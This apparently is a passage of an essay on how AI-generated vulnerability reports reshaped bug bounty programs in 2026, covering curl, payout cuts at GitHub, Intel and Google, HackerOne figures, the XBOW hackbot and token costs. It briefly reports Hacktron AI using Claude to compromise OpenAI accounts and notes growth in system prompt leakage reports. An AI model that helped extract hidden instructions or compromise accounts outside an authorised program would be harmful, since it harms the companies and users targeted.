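Many of the newer reports describe real problems but exaggerate them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reviews 45 claimed vulnerabilities that a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent in one email on 5 November 2026. The maintainers confirmed five, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. In another post that autumn, Stenberg writes that slop has practically disappeared since the spring and that curl now has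 the harder problem of "high volume, high quality" reports.

By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. At the mid-2025 rate of about two reports a week, with 5% of them valid, it would have confirmed about five in a full year. This strongly supports what Stephens says about supply, but only for bugs in general. He was talking about critical bugs, and Stenberg says more than 90% of submissions to curl in recent years were below high severity.

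People do find serious flaws with AI, though the best examples tend to involve specialists rather than "anyone" with a subscription. In September 2026, *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026) reported that the security startup Hacktron AI had used Anthropic's Claude to help exploit flaws at OpenAI. The startup compromised employee accounts and reached an internal code repository.

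### What companies pay

Several companies have cut or stopped their payouts, some before Stephens's post and more since. In April 2026, Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reported that HackerOne had stopped taking submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws found in widely used open-source software. AI had sped up reporting so much that the recipients couldn't check the reports and fix the flaws fast enough. The software group Nextcloud suspended its own program the same month.

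GitHub followed in July. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), the company cut rewards in its public program by at least half at every severity level. A critical bug used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more. According to GitHub's new price list (2026), it now earns a fixed $10,000, and a medium one earns $2,000. Hunters in GitHub's invite-only program can still get $30,000 or more for a critical bug.

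In September, *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Intel had stopped paying for vulnerabilities, though a single critical one could until recently earn $100,000. In October, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Google had since paused its open-source program because of a flood of AI submissions.

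Total spending has risen, however. HackerOne's customers paid hunters $81 million in the year covered by its 2025 report and $89.1 million in the year covered by the next. Dividing those totals by the number of valid reports shows that the average payment barely changed, from about $954 to $966. But most of the second year came before the surge. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague, the CEO, says payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and faster still in the third quarter.

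Google's bug bounty spending also grew, from $7.5 million in 2021 to $17 million in 2025, according to Blizine (2026). That growth came before the surge too, so it isn't much evidence of how Google will respond.

If submissions rose 76% and payouts rose 26% over roughly the same months, companies spent more in total, but the average submission earned about 28% less. Sprague herself expects routine findings to become harder to earn money from. So "payouts are down" fairly describes what a hunter can expect for an ordinary bug in a public program, but not the market as a whole.

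The claim about demand also needs qualifying, because companies are asking for some new kinds of testing. Sprague says the number of programs that include AI systems in their scope doubled in two years. But companies' capacity to fix flaws hasn't kept up, and a company with a growing backlog has little reason to pay for more findings. The backlog of valid, unfixed reports at HackerOne grew 131% from 2024 to 2026, although companies now fix critical flaws 61% faster. In the same research, 70% of security leaders said validated findings were reaching them faster than their teams could deal with them.

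Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 but kept supporting paying customers. This was close to an experiment measuring demand for support, because a worried company could have bought a support contract. Stenberg (2026) reports in *What the bliss taught us* that none did, and concludes that curl's commercial users weren't worried.

Most of these closures involve open-source software, where AI has an advantage because anyone can download the code and give it to a model. Lee says HackerOne programs with open-source code in scope had especially high submission rates, with many duplicates, because several researchers were running AI scanners on the same files. A hunter testing a private web application usually can't see its code, so the collapse of open-source bounties may not spread to the rest of the market in the same form, though the cases of Intel and GitHub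 are reasons not to count on that.

Curl's experience is still bad news for anyone who hunts for bugs in open-source code for money. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now rules out rewards, yet the project gets more good reports than when it paid. Slop has ended at curl, but Google seems to have a similar problem now. According to Сизов (2026), in *Google заморозила свою програму винагороди за помилки з відкритим кодом*, Google blamed the freeze of its open-source rewards program on a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

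### Competition from platforms and hackbots

Some hunters fear that HackerOne and Bugcrowd will train AI on their reports, or use AI to clear out a customer's bugs before hunters can find them. Stephens isn't worried. According to tl;dr sec, he thinks one more competitor wouldn't change much because hunters already compete with companies' internal security teams and their AI, other top hunters' automation, and startups such as XBOW, Ethiack and Penligent that build AI for attacking systems.

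This seems right about clearing out bugs, which a company's own security team can do anyway, but it's less convincing about training. A startup has to discover a hunter's new trick, whereas a platform receives a written explanation of it, with steps to reproduce the flaw. A platform that trained on those reports could try the same trick on every other customer. HackerOne (2026) says its commitment not to train or fine-tune AI models won't change, so hunters there are relying on the company to keep it.

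In 2025, XBOW's hackbot had already become the first non-human to top HackerOne's US leaderboard, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. A hackbot is an AI system that looks for flaws with little or no human guidance, and XBOW's had reported 285 vulnerabilities. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW credited the result to checking each finding with ordinary, predictable code instead of asking a language model whether the flaw was real.

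The leaderboard ranked hunters by reputation, which depends on how many bugs they report and how many the companies accept, rather than by earnings. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* points out that XBOW had made less than $40,000 since opening its account in February 2024. That is at most about $140 for each of its 285 vulnerabilities, compared with an average HackerOne bounty of $1,090 at the time. XBOW found many bugs, but they weren't worth much to the companies that received them.

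Human hunters carried on after that, and HackerOne's payouts grew. Most hunters now use AI, though, so this doesn't show that people beat it. In a survey by the bug bounty platform YesWeHack, 91% of hunters used AI tools. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* describes a leaderboard changed to recognise both solo hackers and AI-assisted groups.

Sprague thinks people are still better at judging what a flaw means for a particular business, such as a refund process that people can abuse or an approval step they can skip. Stephens made a similar point in 2020, citing an API leak that scanners missed. Sprague wouldn't say how long the advantage will last. HackerOne's business depends on people continuing to find bugs that its customers' tools miss. Her own chief product officer, Nidhi Aggarwal, has said that AI is increasingly exploiting complex attack paths.

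The security researcher Thomas Ptacek expects people to have much less left to do. In an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, he predicts that a substantial amount of high-impact vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, will consist of pointing an AI agent at source code and telling it to find flaws. He thinks agents suit the work because they combine broad knowledge with pattern matching and brute force. Curl's experience over the year fits his prediction well. It is harder to say how far the prediction applies to the live websites where Stephens has mostly hunted, because an agent there has to work out the rules of the business from outside.

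### The cost of taking part

Stephens does worry about the price of AI. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and an agent uses huge numbers of them as it reads code and tries attacks. According to tl;dr sec, he says top hunters now spend hundreds to thousands of dollars a month. If everyone has to spend that much to compete, a talented hacker will no longer be able to break into the field from anywhere, which is what he values about bug bounties.

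A hunter can avoid some of the cost by running a smaller model several times. YesWeHack describes research by the hacker LiveOverflow, who compared models on two previously unknown flaws in a real program. He argued that a small model that finds a flaw 50% of the time would be a better buy than a large one that finds it 90% of the time at ten times the price. Four attempts with the small model would find the flaw about 94% of the time, for 40% of the cost of one attempt with the large model.

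That calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If the small model misses a flaw because it can't follow the reasoning, running it again won't help, and those difficult flaws are probably the ones that still pay well.

Good records help too. The same issue of tl;dr sec describes a system built by Andy Gill, who hunts for flaws in Windows and macOS software. The system saves every dead end so that later searches can skip it. By the twentieth search on the same subscription, each finding costs a fraction of what it did in the first.

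AI has also removed some old barriers. Stephens spent months without finding a valid bug even though he was a working pentester. Stenberg writes that producing a working demonstration of a flaw used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's job but now takes "just a prompt or two". A beginner who can afford a basic subscription may be better placed than Stephens was, though only until everyone else has used the same prompt.

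Stephens's two worries also partly offset each other. If high token prices drive hunters away, fewer people will submit bugs, and payouts should fall less. But the remaining hunters would be the ones with money, which is the outcome he fears.

Newcomers also face obstacles unrelated to tokens. HackerOne now makes people verify their identity before they can submit to a bounty program. GitHub has raised the signal score it requires in its public program. Signal measures how often a hunter's past reports were valid, so the change puts someone with no past reports at a disadvantage. Payment may also take longer, which matters more to someone with a large monthly AI bill. YesWeHack's *How LLMs are changing Bug Bounty*, an interview with the hunter Aituglo, mentions longer payout cycles as one result of the extra submissions.

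### What he advises hunters to do

Stephens recommends following hunters who turned their automation into companies. His examples include Shubham Shah at Assetnote, Frans Rosén at Detectify, and Rishiraj Sharma and Sandeep Singh at ProjectDiscovery. A company can sell the same scan to many customers, so the company doesn't depend on being first to report each bug.

All of these people succeeded at it. Stephens built several large scanning systems himself and then switched them off, and the businesses he later founded sell pentests and marketing. A hunter who can't afford thousands of dollars a month for tokens will probably also struggle to pay for a startup's first year.

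He also tells hunters to use AI to look for classes of bug that nobody else has examined. This extends his earlier advice to look for neglected flaws, which AI makes faster to follow. AI products are one place to start. Valid reports of AI vulnerabilities on HackerOne grew 222% in two years, and reports of system prompt leakage, in which an outsider gets a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, grew 557%.

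Other people can now copy a discovery much faster. Stenberg writes that when curl announces a vulnerability and its fix, an "army of AI-using researchers" feeds both to their models to look for similar mistakes. In 2021, readers of Stephens and Hawa's list of overlooked flaws had to learn each technique and try it by hand. A hunter who finds a new class of bug today may have only until the first public fix to check every other target for it, and will need the automation ready before then.
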